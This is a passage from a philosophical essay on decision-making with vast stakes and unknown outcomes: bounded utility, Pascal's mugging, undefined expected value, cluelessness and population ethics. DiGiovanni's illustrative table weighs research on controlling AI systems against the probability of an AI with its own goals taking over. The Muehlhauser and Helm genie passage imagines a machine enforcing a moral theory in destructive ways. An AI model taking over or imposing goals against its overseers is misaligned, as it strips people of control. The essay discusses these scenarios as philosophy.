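One response is to put an upper limit on value. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require such a limit. Suppose, for illustration, that saving *n* lives has the value

*n*/(*n* + 10 billion)

which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The expected value of a donation to Charity Z is then below 10<sup>−26</sup>, while saving one life for certain is worth about 10<sup>−10</sup>, so you should give to Charity A.

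This formula gives troubling results near the limit. It ranks saving 990 billion people for certain above a 98.9% chance of saving any larger number. If 990 billion happy lives have already happened, ten billion more are worth about 1/5,000 as much as the first ten billion, so a decision about the future could depend on how well life went in antiquity. Kosonen adds that, close enough to the limit, a chance of one extra headache can outweigh an equal chance of vastly more happy lives. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) considers the problems with avoiding unlimited value serious enough to justify extending decision theory to cover it, even though the extended theory has many surprising consequences.

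Ordinary choices also cannot show where the limit is. When only a few thousand lives are at stake, the formula gives almost the same answers as counting lives, whether it uses 10 billion or 10<sup>30</sup>. But with 10<sup>30</sup>, donating to Charity Z is again about ten times better than donating to Charity A.

Another old idea is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000. That was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, a risk he thought reasonable people disregard. The mathematician Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has more recently suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. Anyone who adopts such a threshold still has to accept fanatical bets with probabilities just above it. They also need a rule for how finely to describe outcomes, since any event becomes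 improbable if described in enough detail.

Small chances can also add up. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with its own operator and a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are a million systems, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance. If all the operators fire, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.995%. If they all follow Buffon, nobody fires. The operators could instead consider their joint chance, but then whether one of them should fire depends on how many others exist, even if the others are too far away for that operator to affect.

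Some philosophers would ignore only possibilities they know to be false, and you may well know that the mugger is lying. Kosonen objects that such knowledge is easy to lose. Someone may know that a lottery ticket won't match all seven numbers, then stop knowing it after the first five match. She shows that such a person can, like the fanatic, pay for something they could have had for free.

Hanson's reply concerns promises that affect many people. If 10<sup>27</sup> people exist, very few of them can each control what happens to all the others, so your credence that you are one of those few should be at most about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. That credence should shrink in proportion as the promised number grows, so paying saves at most about one life in expectation, however large the promise.

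Kosonen's version of the mugging weakens this ingenious reply, because the stranger offers to extend your own life, and having great influence over your own future is much less surprising than having it over 10<sup>27</sup> strangers. The penalty also depends on self-sampling, a disputed rule for reasoning about observers under which you are unlikely to be the one person in control. Another disputed rule, self-indication, gives a world with 10<sup>27</sup> people 10<sup>27</sup> times the starting weight, which cancels the penalty.

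Evidence creates a further difficulty. Suppose the stranger does something that is a billion times as likely if the promise is true as if it is false. Your credence in the promise rises from 10<sup>−27</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup>, and the expected number of lives saved rises to a billion. You should then pay, even though you are still almost certain that the promise is false.

A more modest response is to distrust the estimate too much to act on it, since nobody can tell a probability of 10<sup>−26</sup> from one of 10<sup>−36</sup>. But as with the collider safety reports, doubt about a tiny probability does not make it negligible. If you think the two values equally likely to be correct, your overall probability is their average, about 5 × 10<sup>−27</sup>, and Charity Z still saves five lives in expectation.

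Distrust works better if it grows with the size of the promise. The philosopher Peter Baumann argues that credence should fall faster than the promised value rises. If credence is inversely proportional to the square of the promised value, a tenfold larger promise is worth only a tenth as much in expectation. If it is inversely proportional to the square root, the larger promise is worth about three times as much. People have long experience of promises of £10 or £10,000, but none that shows how fast credence should fall near 10<sup>27</sup> lives. Baumann's reply is probably good enough against a stranger in the street, who has an obvious motive to lie. It doesn't help with the devil's offers, where the odds are stipulated, or with a physical model in which large outcomes are not especially improbable.

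### When there is no expected value

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that every choice people make may fit a model in which the future's expected value is undefined, although every possible outcome has a finite value.

The Cauchy distribution shows how this can happen. Imagine standing one metre from an endless straight wall and pointing a laser at it in a random direction. Let *v* be how many metres to the right of the nearest point the dot lands, with negative numbers for the left. The probability density of *v* is

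1/(π(1 + *v*<sup>2</sup>))

Half of all dots land within a metre of the centre. The expected value is undefined, even though the symmetry suggests zero, because the right side of the wall contributes plus infinity and the left side minus infinity.

Averaging more laser dots doesn't give a more stable result. If you win or lose £1 on each toss of a fair coin, your average result after 10,000 tosses will be within about 2p of zero 95% of the time. But the average position of 10,000 laser dots is still more than a metre from the centre half the time, just as a single dot is, because the most extreme results tend to grow in proportion to the number of dots. Among a million dots, there is nearly an even chance that at least one lands more than a million metres away, which is enough by itself to move the average by more than a metre. An impossibly long record would eventually reveal Charity Z's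 average, but the average of results from a Cauchy distribution never settles.

Wilkinson's simple model of the distant future produces a distribution with even more frequent extremes. He assumes that life spreads into separate clusters, perhaps in different galaxies, which the expansion of the universe carries too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. Each cluster may die out or found new ones. The total value of the future depends on the clusters' combined lifespan and on whether life in them is good or bad on average.

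The expected total can be very sensitive to the rates. If clusters die out at a rate of 1% per century and found new ones at 0.9%, a single cluster and its descendants will last an expected 1,000 centuries between them. If the founding rate is 0.99%, the expected total is 10,000 centuries. At 1%, the clusters are still certain to die out eventually, but the expected total is infinite. (If they multiply faster than they die out, they may last forever, and Wilkinson sets infinite outcomes aside.) Since life may be good or bad, there is both an infinite positive contribution and an infinite negative one, as with the wall.

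The expected total is also infinite for someone who thinks every gap between the two rates from 0 to 1 percentage point is equally likely, because of the gaps close to zero. The result therefore does not depend on the coincidence of exactly equal rates.

Any credence in the model, however small, makes the overall expected value of every available action undefined. Someone who judges actions only by their expected total value then cannot say that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical prospects are equally good.

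Clusters may be unable to multiply without limit, because the cosmic expansion that would isolate them also limits how much matter they could reach. Wilkinson grants that endless growth may be impossible but denies that anyone knows it is, and he mentions speculative physics in which civilisations create new universes. A critic can object that this resembles the mugging, since the conclusion again depends on one improbable story. But the critic can avoid the conclusion by assigning probabilities only if the story gets a probability of exactly zero, which is hard to justify for a possibility in physics that nobody has ruled out.

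### Wilkinson's repair

Wilkinson's solution changes how the average is calculated. Wilkinson ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and cuts off the same small share of probability at each end, say the worst 1% and the best 1%. Wilkinson then calculates the expected value of what remains and finds the number it approaches as the share shrinks towards zero. For the laser dots, the two sides cancel at every step, so the answer is 0. Adding one saved life to every outcome raises the answer by the value of one life, so saving the child is better than doing nothing. To compare more complicated options, Wilkinson matches their outcomes rank by rank, worst with worst and best with best, and applies the same method to the differences.

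An obvious objection is that the equal cuts are arbitrary. If you always cut twice as much probability from the right as from the left, the value of the laser dots approaches −0.22 instead of 0. Wilkinson replies that only equal cuts consistently give symmetrical gambles their midpoint. That is a good reason for someone who is already sure that a symmetrical gamble is worth its midpoint, even when its expected value is undefined. That confidence presumably comes from ordinary gambles, where the midpoint and the expected value are the same.

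The method also violates independence, one of the four axioms behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Under this axiom, an option that is better than another should remain better when you mix each with the same chance of the same third option. Wilkinson answers that any theory for these gambles must give up either independence or some other very plausible principle. He also concedes that his method might fail in more complicated models of the future.

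Wilkinson's model restores comparisons between actions, but its practical consequences may be harder to accept. If the model is right and the future is more likely to be good than bad, then any increase in the probability that humanity survives to reach that future, however small, is better than improving any finite number of present lives. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory will have this result.

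He also considers giving less and less weight to additional value as outcomes become extreme. If the weight falls strongly enough, the future's expected value is defined again, and present lives can matter in comparison. He reports an objection from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who suggests that people should settle their attitude to risk in simple cases where their judgements are clear, instead of choosing whichever attitude removes a paradox. But the stakes in those simple cases are far too small to show how much weight an enormous future should get.

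## Outcomes nobody has thought of

Even Wilkinson's repaired version of expected value starts from a list of possible outcomes, as do the evidential, causal and functional theories of choice. Whoever writes such a list can include only outcomes they have thought of.

### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage illustrated his theory in 1954 with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Because the egg is either good or rotten, the three acts have six possible results, from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five wasted eggs. She picks the act with the highest expected value.

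Savage restricted the theory to "small worlds", where someone can write out such a table. His son, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), quotes him comparing this approach to the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposite approach to "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds*, by the economist Ken Binmore, says that people can always plan ahead in a small world, but that in a large world they can't deal with some problems until they reach them. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. So one of its founders accepted a version of the doubt about these theories, for reasons unrelated to a singularity.

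Being unaware of a possibility is different from thinking it improbable. A cook who gives her guest a one in a thousand chance of an egg allergy can add the allergy to her decision table and decide whether to ask. A cook who has never heard of egg allergies can't do this, because she assigns them no probability at all, not even zero. Bayesian reasoners can never raise a credence of zero, but this cook might take the possibility seriously as soon as someone mentioned it. On the usual, probably mistaken account of Castle Bravo, its designers were similarly unaware of the lithium-7 reaction.

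Coherence arguments don't reveal such gaps. A bookmaker can exploit Anna's two credences of 0.6 because Anna and the bookmaker can both describe the bets. The bookmaker can't offer her a bet on an outcome that neither of them has thought of.

### When a new possibility turns up

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, extended the theory to people who discover new possibilities. Their rule leaves the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. They derive it from axioms about choice, including one that a discovery should not change someone's preferences between bets on only the old possibilities.

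Suppose the cook gives "fresh" a credence of 0.75 and "rotten" 0.25. Her flatmate then mentions that people sometimes put hard-boiled eggs back in the box. If she gives this new possibility a credence *d*, the rule multiplies each old credence by 1 − *d*:

| | Fresh | Rotten | Hard-boiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remark | 0.75 | 0.25 | not considered |
| After, if *d* is 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
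| After, if *d* is 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

"Fresh" stays three times as probable as "rotten" in every row, so the rule permits both new sets of credences and doesn't determine *d*. The cook can ask her flatmate how often this happens, or spin the egg, since boiled eggs spin more smoothly. Someone who has just thought of a new way for a singularity to go wrong has no past cases to ask about and no similar test to run.

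Keeping the ratios can also be a mistake. Suppose the cook gave "rotten" as much as 0.25 only because of a faint smell in the kitchen, and her flatmate then points out that a blocked drain can smell like that. If this had never occurred to her, she should become more confident that the egg is fresh, and the ratio should change. The rule works best when the new possibility is simply another rival to the old ones, and badly when discovering it changes what the existing evidence means.

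### Leaving room for "something else"

A cautious person can reserve some probability for possibilities they have missed, which philosophers group together as the catch-all hypothesis. But to revise that probability, a Bayesian needs the hypothesis's likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory implied, and suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it. The correct explanation, Einstein's theory of gravity, did not exist until 1915. Until then it was part of the catch-all, "some theory nobody has thought of", which does not imply any particular rate at which the orbit should turn.

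The probability that a measurement would have under "something else" can matter a great deal. Suppose two known explanations start with probabilities of 60% and 30%, and "something else" starts with 10%. A measurement then comes in that had a 1% chance under the first explanation and 0.1% under the second. If it had a 50% chance under "something else", the probability of "something else" rises to 89%. If it had a 0.1% chance, that probability falls to 1.6%. In both cases the first explanation ends up 20 times as probable as the second, so scientists can compare known theories without knowing much about those nobody has thought of.

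People making decisions often can't avoid the problem this way, because expected value includes every outcome. Suppose a donation saves 100 lives through its known effects, and there is a 1% chance that it will change the number of lives saved by a million through some other effect. Depending on its direction, that possible change raises or lowers the expected value by 10,000 lives, which is much more than the 100 from the known effects. The cook can ignore her catch-all because little in it could matter as much as the omelette, and because people have been making omelettes for a long time.

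### From Lenman to Greaves

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used unforeseeable effects to argue against consequentialism, the view that right and wrong depend only on the consequences of acts. He imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany in 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. The woman is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any act changes who meets whom and when, and so who is later born. Lenman argued that the foreseeable effects of an act are a tiny part of its total effects, so we are clueless about which acts have the best consequences.

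A common reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. Delaying a stranger by a minute may change which child he later conceives, and that child may have a tyrant among its descendants. But the child he would otherwise have had is just as likely to have one. Someone with no evidence to distinguish the two cases can reasonably decide by the effects they can foresee.

In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for such cases but argued that it fails for others. In cases of what she called complex cluelessness, there are reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Giving people bed nets, for example, prevents deaths from malaria. It also affects population growth, which may help or harm an economy, and changes how many animals people farm. These effects are systematic, and there is no reason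 to expect them to cancel out.

One way to represent this state of mind is with the set of all probability distributions that the evidence leaves open. Under the *maximality rule*, you should prefer one act to another only if its expected value is higher on every distribution in the set. Otherwise you may choose either. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that this plausible rule conflicts with many of the priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

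### DiGiovanni's argument

Anthony DiGiovanni went further in a sequence of essays that includes *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). The essays are about impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare however far away they are in space or time. A later summary, *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), sets out three premises:

- To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could take every possible consequence into account, would give it a higher expected value.
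- If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason.
- Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds. Part of his reason is unawareness. People have not thought of some outcomes at all, and they can describe others only in broad terms, such as "misaligned AI takes over", which cover futures of very different value.

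DiGiovanni illustrates this with research on controlling AI systems that may not share their developers' goals. In one of his examples, the research makes a takeover by such systems less likely, but its overall effect depends on how good a future run by benevolent humans would be:

| Future | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with its own goals takes over | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
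| Benevolent humans in control | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans in control | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Effect on expected value** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

DiGiovanni says that he made the numbers up, and that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for more precise ones. The second estimate looks strange because it makes a future run by benevolent humans worse than one run by AI, but the research does harm on less extreme estimates too. With the other numbers fixed, it does harm unless the benevolent future is worth at least 1.42, about twice as much as the AI takeover. The threshold is this high because almost half of the probability taken from the AI takeover goes to "anything else", which the example values at zero. Whether the research does harm therefore depends heavily on the value given to "anything else".

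According to DiGiovanni, people can trust their judgement even when they are unaware of some possible outcomes, if they understand how their acts produce results or have a long record of success in similar cases. Both conditions hold when someone makes an omelette. He thinks neither holds when people judge an act's total consequences, where they have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. For example, early warnings about dangerous AI may have helped inspire the companies now building it.

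He does not conclude that nothing matters. People can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate that do not depend on the total consequences.

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* and a prize competition for replies. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays, but that the judges withheld the largest prize because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the judges were DiGiovanni himself, Mogensen, and Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with key points of the argument.

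### Do the unknown effects cancel?

The reply that worked for the delayed stranger is harder to apply here. DiGiovanni objects that a newly discovered consideration is evidence about the ones you haven't discovered, which breaks the symmetry. If you learn of one way a campaign could backfire, you may have reason to suspect others.

By itself this doesn't refute the reply. Unknown effects could balance now even if a later discovery would tip them, just as a bet on a fair coin is balanced before the toss. The objection is stronger when it relies on discoveries people have already made, since these are evidence now. A reader suggested adjusting estimates if past discoveries show which way they err. DiGiovanni answered that past discoveries point in several directions and that it is unclear how much each should count. People also tend to think of some kinds of possibility more readily than others,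 so the possibilities they know about can be a biased sample. For example, someone who likes to act may notice mostly the benefits of acting.

The reply therefore succeeds when there is no evidence about the unknown effects. But if there is evidence on both sides, anyone who claims that it balances exactly should give reasons for thinking so.

### Are coarse descriptions enough?

Everyone relies on coarse descriptions of outcomes. A die can come to rest in a vast number of positions, but people bet on a six without listing them. Richard Ngo objects more broadly that ordinary decisions also involve vague models and unforeseen outcomes, yet the people making them aren't clueless.

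A coarse description of an outcome is harmless when the details it leaves out don't affect the outcome's value. The gambler values all the positions of the die with a six on top equally. But an impartial altruist cares about details that "AI takes over" leaves out, such as whether anyone in that future is suffering. DiGiovanni tests whether a description is too coarse by asking whether a comparison would change if you filled in the missing details in a different but equally reasonable way, and in his example it would.

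*The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler's entry, argues that no clear line separates descriptions that are fine-grained enough from those that are too coarse. It also constructs contrived cases in which an impartial preference seems justified. DiGiovanni's conclusion covers every pair of acts, so it is too strong as stated if even one of these cases works. But some descriptions can still be clearly too coarse and others clearly fine-grained enough, even if the line between them is vague, and contrived exceptions are little help to someone choosing a career.

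Other critics point out that forecasters beat chance on hard political questions without listing every way events might unfold. As with forecasts of extinction, that skill may not carry over to guesses about the total consequences of an act. Nobody ever learns those consequences, so no one has been able to check whether such guesses are better than chance.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the argument to radical scepticism about the external world, which also sets a standard of proof that hardly any belief can meet. The comparison supports trusting a strong judgement that you cannot fully defend, such as the judgement that saving a child is better than letting her drown. But that judgement may have other sources, such as a duty to rescue, so DiGiovanni can agree that you should save her and deny only that you know it leads to a better future overall.

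### Changing the rule of comparison

Some critics accept the vague probabilities but reject the maximality rule. Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize with *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that a single outlier can decide the result. If one act has a much higher expected value than another under 999 of 1,000 admissible distributions, and a slightly lower one under the last, the rule gives no preference between them. Vinding suggests preferences could come in degrees. One simple version compares the midpoints of the two acts' ranges of expected value.

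Clifton objected that this version can reverse its verdict when the same background is added to both options. In Vinding's example, the background is a prospect that neither act affects, and its expected values under the four admissible distributions are −1, −1, 1 and 1.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Act B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
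| A plus background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A is better than B without the background, but adding the background reverses the ranking. Vinding replies that this may be acceptable, since people should care about the total. But the background could be the welfare of people in a distant galaxy, and it is hard to see why that should decide between A and B if neither act affects them. Some versions of the graded approach may avoid this problem, and the complaint about outliers still applies.

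Elliott Thornley won first prize with an argument that uses the maximality rule itself. Suppose you can save 100 people if some statement is true, save 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. You are so clueless about the statement that your admissible credences in it run from below 1% to above 99%. Neither gamble beats the certain option at every admissible credence, since each saves less than one person in expectation at one end of the range. But if you toss a coin to choose between the gambles, you save 50 people in expectation however probable the statement is. So even under the maximality rule, the coin toss is better than saving one person for certain.

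Thornley recommends choosing an act that is uniquely best on at least one admissible distribution. Aldred and Tremlett report that Clifton admired the argument but thought that being uniquely best on one distribution was very weak support for an act. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one distribution, while on another it is terrible and leaving to campaign for a pause is best. So Thornley shows that some impartial preferences can be justified, but his advice leaves people free to choose between opposite careers.

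People who refuse to compare some options also face a coherence argument. Suppose you think neither of two charities is better than the other, and you hold a ticket that sends £101 to the first. You may swap it for one that sends £100 to the second, and then swap that for one that sends £100 to the first. The first charity now gets £1 less, and nothing has been gained in return. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes you must ignore your earlier choices. If you remember the first ticket, you can refuse the second swap, even though you think neither charity is better. As with the fanatic's St Petersburg ticket, the threat of a sure loss doesn't settle which principle to give up.

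### Learning more before acting

If people don't know enough to act, they could study the problem, save money, or help wiser successors gain influence. In hindsight, someone in 1800 who promoted peace and learning seems to have chosen well without foreseeing the next two centuries. Vinding adds that people can use such resources on considerations that nobody has thought of yet, so unawareness is a reason to build them up.

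I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a Bayesian reasoner's best choice. This supports private study, but the proof averages over everything the reasoner might learn, so it requires another complete list, this time of possible findings. It also doesn't cover research that other people use, and a paper on the dangers of a technology may teach someone how to build it.

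In his comments on Vinding's essay, DiGiovanni similarly thinks that side effects could easily outweigh the intended benefits. Vinding accepts that they may be large, but denies that this makes all comparison impossible. The discussion *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* asks why learning should stop helping with the impartial good when it helps almost everywhere else. The general record of learning is some evidence that it would help here too, particularly when the learner can keep dangerous results private. But that record covers only gains that people could observe, and much of it leaves out the animals that industrial farming has harmed since 1800.

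### Judging by the effects one can assess

The remaining reply, known as bracketing, is to set aside the effects you are clueless about and choose based on the rest. Someone deciding whether to donate bed nets knows that the nets save children's lives but has no idea whether the distant effects are good or bad. Under bracketing, saving the children is a reason to donate, and the distant effects are not a reason for or against donating.

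One second-prize essay applied this person by person, so that an act is better if it is better for someone and you can't say that it is worse for anyone. Aldred and Tremlett quote two objections from the judges. DiGiovanni doubts that the method gives much guidance, because a donation for bed nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. Mogensen notes that the result depends on how one identifies future people. If you call whoever would be well off under one option "Twiggy", the other option is certain to be worse for Twiggy.

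The way people group effects can also be arbitrary, and different groupings favour different choices. Someone could consider only "children saved this year", or could start with one way that a donation might raise the risk of extinction. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, by James Aitchison, recommends beginning with the reasons for and against particular acts instead of estimating the welfare of the whole world. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, by Ville Kokko, also defends limited reasoning for people whose motives are impartial.

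These methods are workable and fit how most people already decide to help others. They don't show that the chosen act makes the world better overall, which is the claim DiGiovanni disputes. Someone who adopts them should probably give more weight to present suffering and less to the far future, because far-future effects are usually the ones that have to be set aside.

DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where discoveries have often overturned earlier conclusions and in fields where they rarely have, to see which methods hold up as such discoveries become more common. If every method got worse at the same rate, that would support his pessimism about the far future, while a method that barely got worse would be a better candidate for extrapolation. However, the study could only include fields where people eventually found out what they had missed.

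## Moral theories outside the cases they were built on

A forecaster who could list every possible outcome of an act and its correct probability would still need a moral theory to rank the outcomes. But the familiar cases people use to compare moral theories may not be enough to determine which one is right.

### Alexander's train map

Scott Alexander argued in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, a 2018 post on Slate Star Codex, that moral theories which agree about familiar cases can disagree sharply about unfamiliar ones. He began with surveys of happiness, in which Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when people rate how meaningful their lives are. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, and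 Alexander suggests that children learn the word "happy" from obvious examples like these. One child may learn a rule that gives more weight to how people rate their lives, and another a rule that gives more weight to their emotions. The two might agree about 99.9% of comparisons and not notice the difference until someone asks them whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. Utilitarians (who judge acts by how much welfare they produce), religious believers and people who live by strict rules all condemn stealing from the poor and approve of giving to charity. But in his examples, a utilitarian with unlimited power might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a believer might have everyone sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares this to the trains around San Francisco. The Red Line and the Green Line follow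 the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but then one goes to Richmond and the other to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Discussions of how to arrange the world after a singularity correspond to the part of the route well past West Oakland, where the moral theories recommend very different things.

The "tails" of the title are the extreme ends of a distribution. The person with the strongest arms usually has a strong grip, but seldom the strongest. Alexander admitted that morality looks worse than this, because a believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable rather than second best.

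People agree less about familiar cases than has been claimed. Moral theories conflict over eating meat, assisted dying and whether a surgeon may kill one person to save five dying patients with their organs, so familiar cases can rule some theories out. These cases are much less useful for choosing between theories that disagree only about things nobody has yet been able to do.

Alexander's own idea of morality is roughly to follow all the theories at once. Where they diverge, following any one of them leads away from the others, so he expects to find the outcome repugnant whichever theory he picks. One reader suggested a statistical technique that finds the single direction in which several measures vary most. Another replied that this can summarise the measures but can't show which of them matters.

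In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) considered moral theories one at a time by imagining an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and then enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe, exactly and for ever. If you ask it to maximise pleasure, it covers the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure. If you ask it to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If you ask it to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. A list of rules is no safer, because rules can conflict or fail to cover a case.

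Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that nobody has yet found a moral theory we would want enforced everywhere. Some of the horror in their thought experiment comes from the genie that enforces the theory, because it allows no exceptions or second thoughts. People can support a theory without wanting it applied that way. The two also treat readers' disgust at the worlds the genie would create as evidence, although nobody has ever lived in one.

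### Whether moral facts would help

Alexander thought this was a problem only for subjectivists like himself, who hold that morality depends on people's own conception of it. An "ethical naturalist", who believes that moral facts are part of the natural world, can "just do the thing that's actually ethical".

This is good advice for a naturalist who knows what the ethical thing is. But a moral realist, who believes that moral facts exist independently of what people think, still has to find out which theory describes them. If the only evidence is people's judgements about ordinary cases, the realist has the same evidence as Alexander. The driver in the car park had the same problem, although the 24-hour price was a definite fact.

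Naturalists can reply that the word "right" may work like the word "water". People used "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew its chemistry. The samples they called water turned out to be H<sub>2</sub>O, so chemists can now decide whether a liquid on another planet is water by checking whether it is H<sub>2</sub>O. If "right" likewise refers to whatever ordinary examples of right action have in common, researchers might discover what that is and apply it to new cases.

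However, the examples of right acts may share more than one property. People carved jade for centuries as if it were one kind of stone, until a nineteenth-century chemist found that the name covered two different minerals. Similarly, if two properties of right acts have always occurred together, and a singularity produces acts with only one of them, more study of past acts won't show which property the word "right" refers to.

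A moral realist arguably has more to worry about than Alexander does. If there are moral facts, a civilisation could settle happily on the wrong theory and never find out. A subjectivist may think that people who have considered everything and are content with their choice can no longer be wrong about it.

### Total and average welfare

Total and average utilitarianism are a clear example of two theories that agree until someone gains a new power. On the total theory, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. On the average theory, it is the one with the most welfare per person. For *n* people,

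total welfare = *n* × average welfare

so if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one with the higher total also has the higher average. A doctor who decides which patient to treat first, or a parent who divides a cake, gets the same ranking from both theories.

Suppose people can create others at will, perhaps as digital minds, and must choose between two futures. A life at welfare 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

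| | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small future | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion |
| Large future | 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 billion |

The large future ranks higher than the small one on the total theory and lower on the average theory. It has 100 times as many people, each with 1/80 of the welfare, so its total welfare is higher but its average is lower.

On the total theory, however many people have excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The average theory avoids it, but implies that adding tormented people can be better than adding happy ones, which many people find even worse. Suppose someone has to add either 10 billion people at welfare 70 to the small future, or 100 million people in torment at −100. The happy people would lower the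 average from 80 to 75, while the tormented people would lower it only to about 78.

Governments already influence how many people are born, for example through family policy, so the two theories can disagree today. But experience with such policies doesn't test the theories. Even if statisticians measured both the total and the average perfectly after a baby boom, supporters of each theory would accept both figures and still disagree about which one matters. People who score Sleeping Beauty's forecasts disagree in a similar way about whether to count wakings or runs. The ability to create a trillion people would make the disagreement far more important without adding any evidence about who is right.

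### Huemer's argument and the limits of intuition

The only evidence left seems to be argument and thought experiments. The philosopher Michael Huemer used both to defend the Repugnant Conclusion in 2008, in a paper called *In Defence of Repugnance*. His argument compares three futures, shown here with figures that match the ones above:

| Future | Who lives | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
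| A | 10 billion people at 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| A+ | The same people at 81, plus 990 billion others at 0.1 | 909 billion | 0.9 |
| Z | All 1 trillion people at 1 | 1,000 billion | 1 |

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the new people have lives worth living, if only just. Z seems better than A+, because it has more welfare in total and on average, shared equally. If both judgements are correct and "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A.

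Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of these steps. Supporters of the average theory reject the first, so they hold that A+ is much worse than A even though nobody in A+ has any reason to complain. Others reject the first step because A+ is so unequal, although the inequality arose without making anyone worse off.

Huemer trusts the steps more than the feeling that Z is terrible. Judging Z properly requires grasping how much good a trillion slightly good lives contain, and nobody can picture a trillion of anything. People may also judge by which future they would rather live in, and so ignore the 990 billion people who would never exist in A.

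Psychologists and economists have found good evidence that people barely respond to large numbers. In 1992, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The survey also described these numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so some people may have reacted to three small-sounding percentages rather than to the number of birds.

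People also value human lives inconsistently. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh and his colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save from a disease to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 when it killed 290,000. These answers imply that people would pay about $1,100 to save a life in the first case and $100 in the second.

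These findings weaken the intuition that Z is terrible, but they also weaken any direct intuition about A+, which has just as many people. Huemer can answer that his first step doesn't rely on imagining so many people, because it seems just as plausible when it adds a single person with a slightly good life and makes everyone else a little happier. But he then applies a principle that people can judge for one extra person to 990 billion. The devil's offers in the last-year-of-life example were also attractive one at a time. Huemer's argument therefore strongly supports the conclusion only for someone who already trusts small-scale moral principles at enormous scales, and whether to trust them there is the point in dispute.

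### When one person becomes two

Both theories assume that people are easy to count. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a case where this assumption fails. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars uses the record to build an exact replica. The man who wakes on Mars remembers pressing the button that started the scan and has the traveller's shaving cut on his lip. Readers disagree about whether the traveller has gone to Mars or died.

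Years later, the traveller tries a new scanner that damages his heart instead of destroying his body. He will die within days, while his replica on Mars can expect to live another forty years. They talk by video. The replica loves the same wife and promises to look after the children and finish writing the traveller's book. But when the traveller pinches himself, the replica feels nothing, so they seem to be two people.

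Ordinary morality has no rule for this case. If the traveller owes money, it isn't clear whether the replica owes it too. If he committed a burglary last year, the police won't know whether to arrest one man or both. Each debt, crime, promise or vote belongs to one person, and until now each person has had at most one successor the next day.

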